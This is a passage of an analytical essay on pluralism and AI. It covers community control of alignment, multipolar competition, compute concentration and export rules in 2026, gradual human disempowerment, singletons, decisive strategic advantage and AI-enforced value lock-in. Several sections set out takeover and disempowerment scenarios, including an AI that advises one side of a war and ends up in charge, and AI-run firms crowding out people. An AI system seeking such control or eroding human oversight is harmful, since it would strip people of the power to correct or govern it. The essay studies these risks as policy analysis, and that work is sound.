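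Engineers could remove bias from the safety score by making it equally accurate for every group of residents, but the score would still rest on the assumption that a camera can see safety. Mushkani therefore distinguishes *outcome pluralism*, which concerns the variety of a system's answers, from *procedural pluralism*, which concerns who has authority over its categories, evidence and revision. Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism are all forms of outcome pluralism.

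Mushkani's Case A describes a two-year project with 30 community organisations, in which participants proposed 634 concepts for what makes a public space inclusive. Workshops reduced these to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. People then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images from a collection of 13,462. Engineers used the comparisons to train an image generator. Raters preferred its pictures to those of the original model more often than the reverse, but many chose "neutral".

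The engineers had used majority voting to turn these judgments into training targets. A 60 to 40 split went into training as a win for one image, so the minority's view was lost even earlier than in the example of the mine. Majority voting also had no obvious place for a neutral vote, which might have meant that two good things were in conflict, or that a picture couldn't show what mattered, such as whether people would feel welcome there.

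Case A is better evidence of people losing influence in the technical steps after a workshop than of flattening. Mushkani doesn't claim that it is a clear instance of flattening. The participants themselves helped reduce the 634 concepts to six, and any group that wants to act has to simplify. Mushkani takes the case from an earlier project Mushkani co-authored and offers it as an illustration, so it can't show how often people lose influence this way.

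The objection applies to chatbots in a modified form. A chatbot doesn't have to pick from six criteria, and it can write fluently about earth-beings if asked. But developers still decide what counts as a harmful answer, which comparisons raters see and when a question has a correct answer. A villager who dislikes how the chatbot talks about the mountain can argue with it, but that won't change the kind of answer the next villager gets.

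### Moving the decisions elsewhere

Peter and Devlin want communities to take over some of these decisions. They draw on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that powerful institutions produce the kinds of knowledge that make their power seem normal. They argue that alignment lets companies choose which views from the internet to reproduce in a model's output and which to suppress, faster and on a larger scale than any earlier publisher could.

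They also build on Kush Varshney, who called in 2024 for a decolonial approach to alignment. Like Varshney, they object to researchers speaking of aligning AI with "humans" in general, as if everyone wanted the same thing, and to methods whose goal is consensus. They doubt that adding under-represented people to a dataset changes who holds power. Data workers often have poor pay and working conditions, and many try to give the answer they think the client wants, so even a diverse workforce may produce uniform ratings.

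Peter and Devlin propose aligning models for particular uses, allowing conflicting values to coexist, and giving the community concerned a real part in the work. They contrast a chatbot that advises voters with a character in a video game to show that what counts as good alignment depends on the setting. It would also differ between a chatbot for herders and one for mining engineers. They concede that none of this can replace wider social change.

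Freely downloadable models make such a plan more practical, but a community that adjusts one inherits its starting odds, as the formula for the mine shows. If the model gave the community's preferred answer 20 percent of the time, training with a β of 1 on ratings that favour it by 60 to 40 would raise this only to 27 percent. Lowering β would help, but the model would then seldom give the answer that dissenters within the community prefer. Several models from rival companies or states would give people more starting points to choose from, but no control over any of those models.

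The philosopher Travis LaCroix reaches a similar view from economics. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026), he compares an AI system to an agent who acts for several clients at once, including developers, users and people who never chose to use it. Their interests conflict, so no system is aligned without qualification. LaCroix proposes asking whether a system is aligned *enough*, for whom and with what trade-offs, and wants institutions to keep the question open so that affected communities can contest the answer. He identifies the problem well, but those institutions would also need the power to make a model's owner change it.

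### Whether revisable categories are enough

Defenders of pluralistic alignment can reply that all computation and all talk need categories. "Earth-being" and *ayllu* are categories too, and they also leave things out. If no account fully describes the world, as Graeber thought, it is sensible to ask for categories that people can correct. Mushkani largely agrees, and accepts simplification if a system has a limited purpose, its designers give their reasons and record dissent, and the people affected can have the categories changed.

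This reply succeeds against the complaint that calculation is harmful in itself, but it requires a lot from developers. Mushkani distinguishes consultation, where people can only speak, from a right to pause or veto a use and from an appeal that a named person must answer. A company could publish every objection it receives and still change nothing. Participation also takes time, and people who have to explain their mountain to one software team after another may reasonably want to be paid or left alone.

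Some categories should also be rejected. Mushkani would not let a system define safety so that the presence of marginalised people counts as a danger, even if many residents saw it that way. Whoever excludes such a view should say so publicly, explain which rights are at stake and allow an appeal. The Zapatistas made a similar distinction when they wrote that some worlds are lies and injustices. A developer who decides what to exclude for millions of users needs more justification than a village assembly does.

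People who take "many worlds" to mean many cultures in one world want AI systems to know their views and present them fairly. Pluralistic alignment could eventually provide most of what they want. The results so far are poor, but they don't rule out improvement through better data and training.

For people who take "a world where many worlds fit" to mean many self-governing peoples, even very good answers from an AI system would not be enough. A village would need authority over whether officials may use an AI system in decisions about its land, and over how that system describes the land. Procedural rights of the kind Mushkani proposes would provide some of this authority, but only if the company or ministry could not withdraw them at will. The village would therefore need a law protecting those rights, or its own AI system.

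Those who believe in many realities can get part of what they want from an AI system used only for conversation. It could describe Ausangate both as a being that may grow angry and as rock and ore, and leave the question open, as de la Cadena hoped the ministry would do. Leaving it open is much harder when officials ask the system to plan the pit, because the plan will either count the mountain's anger among the risks to the miners or leave it out.

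## The case for many centres of power

A village that wants an AI system to treat its mountain as more than a source of ore needs a developer willing to allow that. If one company or government controls every strong system, the village has no one else to ask when that owner refuses. With many owners, the village can try another, and one owner's mistake need not affect everyone. These are the simplest reasons to want a multipolar outcome. Its supporters disagree about what to build to keep power spread out, and some doubt that spreading it is enough.

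### Living together without agreeing

Yudkowsky hoped that people's wishes might cohere if they knew more and had grown up farther together. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose not relying on that hope. They call the idea that people reasoning under ideal conditions would arrive at a single ethics the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", and they point out that many disagreements persist however much education, information and time people have. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names.

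Their picture of society comes from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours. The patches are communities with their own norms, and the stitches are conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, which work even on people who dislike the results. A woman who loses a lawsuit may obey the ruling because she respects the procedure, or only because she fears the police. Their examples of groups pressing their norms on outsiders include indigenous communities that try to make developers negotiate under traditional land tenure, an example that would fit Ausangate.

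Leibo and colleagues propose building many specialised AI systems, because a single system that has to suit everyone ends up bland. Each system would know its setting well and keep learning from approval and disapproval. The community using it would shape its norms within the limits of the wider society. Authority over each system would be polycentric, meaning that users, app developers, platforms and regulators would each hold some. The researchers expect some people and AI systems to seek power whatever anyone does, so they put more effort into institutions that stop any of them from getting too much.

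However, they add that developers could build all these systems on one foundation model, whose provider would maintain the basic safety rules. A thousand communities might then have assistants that follow local customs, while one company decided which rules no community could change. Peter and Devlin note that many companies already build their products on other firms' models. A wide variety of assistants could thus coexist with very few centres of power.

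### Making defence easier than attack

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) that free and decentralised societies do well where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. Where attack is easy, people fight until the strongest party rules, or they accept a permanent protector. He therefore wants people to speed up the development of protective technologies, especially those that don't give more power to a central authority. He calls this defensive acceleration.

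Buterin gives the example of an imaginary outbreak in 2042. In it, people carry pocket air testers, and a software update lets them detect the new virus. Most buildings already filter their air, and laboratories anywhere can make a vaccine from open instructions. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough for the disease to die out without anyone closing the city. Buterin also wants secure software and hardware, and he prefers AI tools that respond closely to a user over agents that act on their own.

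Defensive acceleration depends on telling defensive technology from offensive technology, and AI that writes code is hard to classify. According to *Open-weight models*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks models anyone can download, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Browser makers could respond by shipping fixes faster, which would also be defensive acceleration, but the case shows that distributing a capable model widely can help attackers first.

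Defensive tools also need someone to pay for them. Buterin acknowledges that avoiding central control rules out many ordinary business models. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, reported that his earlier essay inspired a start-up programme for defensive technology. Even builders who start with good intentions may switch to offensive products if those earn more.

### Tools for cooperating across differences

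Communities that can defend themselves may still have nothing to do with each other. *Plurality* (2024), by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, the economist Glen Weyl and many contributors, argues for technology that helps people collaborate across social differences. Tang had already contrasted the idea with the "singularity", a supposed point at which machines outrun human control, by writing that the plurality is already here.

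One of their main examples is Polis, a program for public consultation. Participants write short statements, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, so arguments don't escalate. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that have support in every group. When Taiwan used it in 2015 to discuss the taxi company Uber, people who disagreed about the company found they agreed on matters such as passenger insurance, and the government used the results in its new rules.

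Weyl also helped to invent quadratic funding, a way to share out public money. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 villagers give a dollar each, the sum of the roots is 100 and the project gets 10,000 dollars, with a public fund paying the difference. A single donation of 100 dollars has a root of 10, so the project would get only the 100 dollars. Projects therefore gain far more from the number of their supporters than from their supporters' wealth. Buterin, who also worked on quadratic funding, reports the criticism that it turns into a popularity contest in which useful but obscure projects get nothing.

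Both tools suit people who have something in common and haven't noticed it. Near Ausangate, Polis might show that herders and would-be miners all want clean springs. It would be less useful to people like Nazario Turpo if most other voters rejected what he said about the mountain, because the program is designed to find statements that different groups agree on. A small people that disagrees with everyone else needs a right to refuse, which no method for finding agreement can provide.

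### Whether technology itself can be plural

The philosopher Yuk Hui thinks that spreading technology among more owners does not solve the deeper problem. In *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), he rejects the assumption that technology is a single thing that some societies have more of than others. He uses the term "cosmotechnics" for the way a people's technical activity joins its moral order to its view of the cosmos.

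One of Hui's examples is an old Chinese story about a butcher, Pao Ding, who has not sharpened his knife in nineteen years. He says he cares more about the Dao, the way of things, than about skill. He lets the blade follow the gaps in the ox and never forces it through bone. A prince watching him says the butcher has taught him how to live. For Hui, the knife, the technique and the ethics belong together, so a manufacturer who took only the technique would have a different practice. He uses cases like this to argue for technodiversity, the claim that different cosmologies can yield different technologies. He doesn't want a return to ancient China, and he criticises "Sinofuturism" for merely speeding up the existing kind of technology under Chinese direction.

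It is harder to say what Hui would have engineers build. His clearest proposal, made with the computer scientist Harry Halpin in 2013, was a social network organised around groups and their shared projects instead of individual profiles. This is a real difference, because the software would be based on another idea of what a person is. But the network would run on the same chips as Facebook, and a vaccine works or fails in the same way whatever cosmology people hold. Technodiversity is most convincing as a claim about what people make machines for and how they organise their lives around them, and Hui has given much less reason to expect it to produce a different kind of microchip.

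### Who holds frontier AI in late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make most of the strongest AI models, and Chinese companies are close behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese firm Moonshot launched in October 2026, outscored one leading model from each of the three on a widely used index and trailed only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). On 4 November, Moonshot released the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can now download and adapt them.

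In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models by how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Using a different measure, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so open-weight models could be further behind the real frontier.

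A lead of only three months is the best evidence that several centres of power can exist. But control of the computing hardware behind AI is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It also reports that the United States had about three quarters of the capacity in large AI clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. According to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

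A free download doesn't remove this dependence. Kimi has 2.8 trillion parameters. 问舟 (2026) calculates in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* that the file takes up about 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression, far too much for a home computer to run. A village could own a copy and still have to rent the machines to run it, quite possibly from one of the five companies.

Governments are also trying to decide how many centres of power there will be. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A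 Brazilian company may therefore need a licence from the American government to buy chips that a qualifying American-owned company in Brazil can buy without one.

The rule may slow the development of China's models, which would also hold back everyone who relies on downloading them. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out. If Moonshot were the only supplier and every new model arrived with the same delay, the gap just before each release would reach about eight months on the old schedule and fourteen on the new one. Other developers would fill part of that gap. In the long run, controls might also push China to build its own complete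 chip industry, which would add another centre of power.

### Rival states and the same dam

Carl Schmitt called the political world a pluriverse in *The Concept of the Political*, more than sixty years before the Zapatista slogan. He meant that a state is a political unit only because other states might become its enemies, and that a single world state would end politics. By this definition, the United States and China already form a pluriverse through their contest over AI, and will continue to unless one of them gains a permanent lead.

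Schmitt wanted this plurality among states but unity within each. He attacked the English pluralists, who thought that churches and trade unions could have as strong a claim on people's loyalty as the state. He joined the Nazi party in 1933. Two superpowers that each imposed one language and one economic plan on everybody within their borders would satisfy Schmitt but deny the Zapatistas the self-government they asked for at San Andrés.

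The Aswan High Dam shows that having more than one centre of power does not necessarily protect different ways of life. In 1956 the United States withdrew an offer to help Egypt build the dam, and the Soviet Union later funded it instead. Egypt gained a great deal from having two powers to turn to. But both had offered to fund the same dam, and its reservoir flooded the homeland of the Nubians, forcing around 100,000 of them to leave their villages in Egypt and Sudan.

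The AI race is somewhat like this. The United States and China disagree much more about who should lead than about what to build. American and Chinese developers compare their models on the same tests of coding and reasoning. Some Chinese developers also train their models on the answers of more capable American ones, a technique called distillation, and a model trained this way is likely to pick up some of the other model's tendencies. The Business Times reports that American safeguards against distillation have delayed a new model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) combines restrictions with a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

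### How competition makes rivals alike

The resemblance may have a broader cause than the habits of these two governments. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that states copy whatever makes their rivals strong because they suffer if they don't. Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) generalised the argument far beyond states.

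Alexander asks readers to imagine a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each earning 1,000 dollars a month. The waste from each farm costs every farm one dollar a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs 300 dollars a month, and if everyone runs one, each farm earns 700. But if one owner then turns his filter off, he earns 999 while the others earn 699 each. Whatever the rest do, turning it off saves him 300 dollars and costs him one. The other owners have the same reason to turn theirs off, and they follow until every farm earns nothing.

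Some of the owners may have seen the lake as sacred and others as a tank, but they end up running identical farms. In Alexander's account, this happens wherever people compete hard for one thing and can gain an advantage by giving up something else they value. Those who refuse fall behind, and the advantage disappears once everyone has made the same sacrifice.

A group can lose its place in the world without anyone attacking it. Suppose two communities start out equally rich. The first hands its economy to AI and grows by 10 percent a year, while the second keeps people in charge and grows by 5 percent. After 50 years, the second community is more than eleven times as rich as it was at the start, but it holds about 9 percent of their combined wealth. After 100 years, it holds about 1 percent.

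"What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how such a process could end in human extinction. In his scenario, companies adopt AI managers because they are faster and cheaper, and the companies that automate most completely outcompete the rest. Over time they trade mainly with each other. Their boards see high profits but can no longer tell what the companies are doing, and regulators can't keep up. Together, the companies slowly use up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch stresses that this requires no single villain, because if one company held back, another would take its place. Making any one AI system obedient to its owner would therefore not stop the process.

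Competition can also make rivals different. Two bakeries on one street may do better if one turns to bread and the other to cakes. The pressure towards sameness is strongest when everybody competes on one measure and the losers disappear, as in war or in markets where only price matters. AI need not develop this way, and Leibo and colleagues imagine specialists that each do well in their own niche. But governments that treat AI as a contest for military and economic supremacy are choosing the kind of competition that makes rivals more alike.

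### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sets out the most detailed version of this worry. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also can't run without people, so whoever is in charge has to keep workers, taxpayers and soldiers fairly content. People notice this second influence less because it has always been there.

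AI could erode people's influence over the economy, the state and culture in stages. Companies would replace workers to avoid being undercut by rivals that do. As wages shrank, households would have less to spend, and businesses would respond less to what they want. The state would come to rely on taxes from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue, where governments have less need of their citizens' consent. Automated police and soldiers would also make the state less vulnerable to a revolt or to an officer who refuses an order. In culture, AI companions and AI-made stories would spread because they are cheap and appealing, and people would have less influence over which ideas survive.

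Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. If citizens ask the state to protect them by paying everyone an income, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. By the end, people have too few resources to change course, and perhaps too few to live on, even though every AI system might have done exactly what its owner asked.

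In a milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many indigenous cultures in North America today, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose peoples have little power in the states around them. Human culture as a whole could end up in the same position, with many worlds flourishing inside a larger one that humans don't control.

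No one has seen this happen, and some steps in the argument are weaker than others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Norway is also a well-known exception to the comparison with oil states. It was a settled democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can outlast the dependence that helped to create them.

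The argument doesn't favour a single centre either, because a world government with an automated army would need its citizens just as little. But many centres add pressure to hurry, since any country or company that keeps people in charge for longer may fall behind one that doesn't.

### Federation, bargaining and defence

The obvious remedy is for the owners of the fish farms to agree on filters and check up on each other. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose work Leibo and colleagues draw on, collected real cases in which people did this without handing control to a single ruler. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers listed the good fishing spots, drew lots for them each year and moved along by one spot every day. Anyone who cheated would meet the rightful user of the spot, so the fishers could enforce the rules themselves.

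A federation of AI powers would need rules that are easy to check. Leibo and colleagues point out that nobody wants to join until others have, and that each member would rather leave the burden to the rest. Buterin's proposal would make cheating hard. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for all such chips or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its own. In an emergency, withholding the signatures could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

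The scheme is clever, but any one of the three bodies could stop nearly all large-scale AI in the world. Buterin distrusts central control more than most people do, yet his scheme still has a central switch, though it can only stop machines and can't direct them.

Bargaining offers another way out. Each fish farmer would gain 700 dollars a month from a deal that everyone kept, and rival states might gain far more by avoiding a war or a catastrophe. Drexler's argument about sharing a growing total applies here too. But people's bargaining power depends on what others need from them. Workers can win concessions today because strikes hurt their employers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that power will shrink, so people would have to make their deals early and get something lasting in return, such as part-ownership of the companies that replace them.

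Defensive technology is the most direct answer to Alexander's argument. Falling behind is fatal only if stronger neighbours can take what the slower community has. In the example of the two communities, the one that keeps people in charge could go on living as it likes with 9 percent of the wealth, or even 1 percent, as long as nobody can conquer it, infect its people or break into its computers. Many villages have wanted roughly this arrangement, in which their members are free at home but matter little to the rest of the world.

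But a neighbour a hundred times richer could displace people without attacking them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI-run businesses could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities became too expensive. Secure software and clean air wouldn't prevent this. Whether the people at the foot of Ausangate could stay would then depend on who holds the title to the land and whether any of them could be tempted to sell.

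## The case that superintelligence forces a single path

People who expect superintelligence often write as if it leaves humanity only one future, but they mean different things by this. Some think every society will end up building the same machines. Others think that one state or AI system will take charge of the world, that one set of values will become permanent, or that everyone will die. Any of these could happen without the others, so each prediction needs its own evidence. For example, several countries could run identical machines and remain rivals.

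### The same machines everywhere

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone decides now. They compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the bottom of a valley even if people put barriers in its way. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

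Barnett and colleagues draw much of their evidence from inventions that people made twice. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had been apart for more than 10,000 years. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, both the Aztecs and the Spanish had irrigated farms, street grids around central plazas, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

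The double inventions are weaker evidence than they look. Hall and Héroult drew on the same chemistry and lived in industrial economies that wanted cheap aluminium, so they show only what people with the same knowledge and wants will find. A list of double inventions also leaves out machines that people could have built but never did. The Aztec comparison avoids the problem of shared knowledge, but it has exceptions. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures, yet nobody there used carts, probably because there were no animals to pull them.

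Barnett and colleagues discuss two technologies that societies turned down. Americans nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but they could burn coal and gas instead. Nobody has cloned a human, but cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. These explanations are reasonable, but together they make the theory hard to test, because almost any refused technology either has a substitute or hasn't had enough time to give anyone an advantage.

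They propose nuclear weapons as the true test, since nothing else gives a state the same power. The result is mixed. Some eighty years after Hiroshima, nine states have nuclear weapons. Many others could build them but haven't, and South Africa dismantled the six it had built. Several of the countries that abstain rely on an ally's weapons, so they haven't really gone without nuclear protection. Even so, governments have kept these weapons from spreading everywhere.

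The essay's stronger argument is about competition. A worker with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room to clean it, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without workers. Firms that replace people will therefore undercut firms that equip them. Alexander's fish farms follow the same logic, and it holds as long as firms compete. Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects to this argument in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, where he accuses Mechanize of denying agency altogether. He grants that humanity is poorly coordinated today, but he thinks its coordination is improving and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose among technologies.

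In *Technocalvinism*, Drago defends a more modest choice, that of speeding up some technologies relative to others. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay and regulation may be possible. A ten-year delay could let people build a defence before the weapon it protects against, which is all that Buterin's defensive acceleration requires.

Even if every society built the same machines, they could still live differently. The Aztecs and the Spanish had similar plazas but spoke different languages and worshipped different gods. Pluriversal thinkers want to protect differences of this kind. The Aztec empire fell in 1521 because the Spanish and their allies had more power, and people who expect superintelligence to produce a single ruler also worry about a gap in power.

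### One power in charge

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. A singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its territory, such as taxation. His main evidence is the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations. He expected better surveillance and AI to make central control easier. People might also come to want a singleton, because it could stop arms races that separate states can't.

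The trend is less steady than this suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mainly because empires broke up. Bostrom listed strong encryption as a force working in the opposite direction. He also warned that a bad singleton would ruin all of civilisation, whereas a badly run state today has neighbours that may overtake it, take in its emigrants or give its reformers a model.

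In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a quicker route, in which a project that pulled far enough ahead in AI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to achieve "complete world domination". The term "decisive strategic advantage" has become influential. A writer for the Lowy Institute found that Silicon Valley's views on AI made more sense once they had learned it.

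In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of the idea led by Katja Grace (2014), one reader offered the Spanish conquests as an example. Cortés and Francisco Pizarro had each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that the victories owed much to European diseases and to the empires' local enemies, many of whom had joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, answered that an AI would find allies too. It might advise one side in a world war and end up in charge when the fighting stopped. The conquests suggest that a small force can take over a divided society, but they don't show how large an advantage it needs.

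### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose AI capability doubles every D months and one developer leads another by L months. The leader is then L/D doublings ahead, which is a factor of 2^(L/D). The table uses a lead of three months, about the gap between the best closed and open-weight models in late 2026.

| Time capability takes to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 times |
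| Three months | 2 times |
| One month | 8 times |
| One week | about 8,000 times |

The same short lead can therefore be trivial or overwhelming, depending on the speed of progress. Bostrom expected AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, which disputes this prediction, says he meant within days or even hours.

An eightfold advantage might still not be decisive. In Grace's discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If the team became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold gain would give it only a modest share of the world's output. An eightfold advantage would matter far more to a country that was already a great power.

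The table also keeps the lead at three months while everything else speeds up, which may be wrong. Kokotajlo once made the same assumption and corrected it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He imagined two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. The leading developer's advantage follows this pattern if each developer keeps all its discoveries secret. If 90 percent of the leader's progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use, the gap in time shrinks a great deal.

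If the leader has 30 secret ideas and the follower finds 10 new ones a month, the follower is three months behind. If general progress becomes ten times as fast and the leader still has 30 secrets, the follower needs only nine days to catch up. The lead and the doubling time both shrink to a tenth, so their ratio doesn't change, and a leader who was 1.2 times as capable before the speedup is still only 1.2 times as capable.

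Theft shortens the lead. If capability doubles every month and the follower steals a month-old copy of the leader's system, a three-month lead falls to one month and the leader's advantage falls from eightfold to twofold. Regulation can have the same effect, for instance if a government makes the leader spend two months on safety tests while the follower keeps working. A rule that delayed only the follower by two months would extend the three-month lead to five and raise the advantage to 32-fold. A pause for both would leave the advantage at eightfold, as long as nothing leaked during the pause.

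Diminishing returns shrink the leader's advantage by lengthening the time capability takes to double. Suppose each improvement is harder to find than the last, until capability takes a year to double instead of a month. The follower is still three months behind, but the leader has gone from being eight times as capable to 1.2 times as capable. A leader who wanted to use a decisive advantage would have to act before then.

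In a forum exchange titled *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one participant argues that secrets will be easier to keep once AI systems do the research, because no humans will know anything worth leaking, so spies will have nobody to recruit. This is plausible for human spies, but someone can still copy a file, and a company that sells access to its system lets rivals see its answers.

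### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also come to dominate the world without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what would happen if machines could do all work. An economy could then use its output to build more machines, which would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up. Larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones.

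In a hypothetical world of two blocs that don't trade with each other, one produces 60 units a year and the other 40. Their growth rates start at 6 and 4 percent and rise in proportion to their output. On Davidson's formula, the larger bloc produces 600 units a year after 15 years and the smaller one 100. The larger bloc's share of output has risen from 60 to 86 percent, and it keeps rising. If both blocs had grown at the same constant rate, that share would have stayed at 60 percent.

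Trade changes the result, because the United States has only about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries traded among themselves, their combined economy would be larger and would pull ahead. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of the world's output. Davidson points out that the United States and its allies together already have that much. The United States alone might also reach about 70 percent if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain, whose share of the world economy rose eightfold.

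Davidson finds it hardest to answer the objection that other countries could copy the leader. American companies would compete to sell their AI abroad, where it could show German workers how to build robots in Germany's existing factories. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban some of its companies' most profitable sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a deliberate, well-coordinated effort.

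Members of such an effort would also have to worry about each other. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this risk would deter a single country, whose government could stop its own regions from breaking away, but it might do more to deter an alliance.

### How fast experts expect AI to improve

Most of these arguments depend on an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does the research that improves AI and progress becomes much faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can stand in for human researchers, even if AI software doesn't improve itself. At ten times today's pace, capability that had been doubling every year would double about every five weeks, and a developer that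 kept a three-month lead would have AI between five and six times as capable as its rival's.

Expert opinion on AI timelines ranged widely in late 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Later in November, in a debate that Patel published, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

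Erdil is one of the three Mechanize founders who call full automation inevitable, so a person can be sure where technology is going and still doubt it will get there quickly. Many economists are more doubtful, and Davidson noted in 2025 that most don't expect even human-level AI to speed up growth significantly.

The case for a singleton depends on one group staying ahead, as well as on how soon capability grows. Someone could agree with Patel about 2030 and still think that four companies will reach that point within weeks of each other, and that espionage will close any remaining gaps.

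### Values that never change

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call a feature of the world locked in once the range of its possible long-run outcomes has narrowed greatly. By this definition, a locked-in society can still change, but only along a few courses. They argue that advanced AI could make such a state last indefinitely. MacAskill restates and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

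Suppose a dominant power wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It builds all police and military machines to refuse orders that break the constitution. It stores copies of the AI in many places, in case an accident or attack destroys one. The working copies will learn and may drift from their purpose, so the original restarts from time to time to check them.

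If the constitution forbids destroying mountains, someone may ask 300 years later whether tunnels count. Today, judges would argue about what the drafters meant. Under this scheme, officials could ask the original AI, which would answer as it would have on its first day. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

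Rulers have wanted permanence before, but they died, and their successors wanted something else. MacAskill thinks technology could remove these causes of change. Rulers might live indefinitely or leave power to digital copies of themselves. They might also design the minds of later generations to approve of the regime, which would leave little need for a secret police. They would not need all this technology at the start. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, and then use those twenty to make itself secure for forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The last chance to prevent lock-in could therefore come before anyone has the means to rule forever.

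The future could become fixed without a world government. Two countries could sign a treaty and have AI systems on both sides enforce it permanently. A world in which defence was always easier than attack could become just as fixed, because whoever held a territory when conquest became impossible would keep it. This complicates Buterin's hope that easy defence will protect free communities, since it would also protect a mining company if the company's private army held Ausangate at that point.

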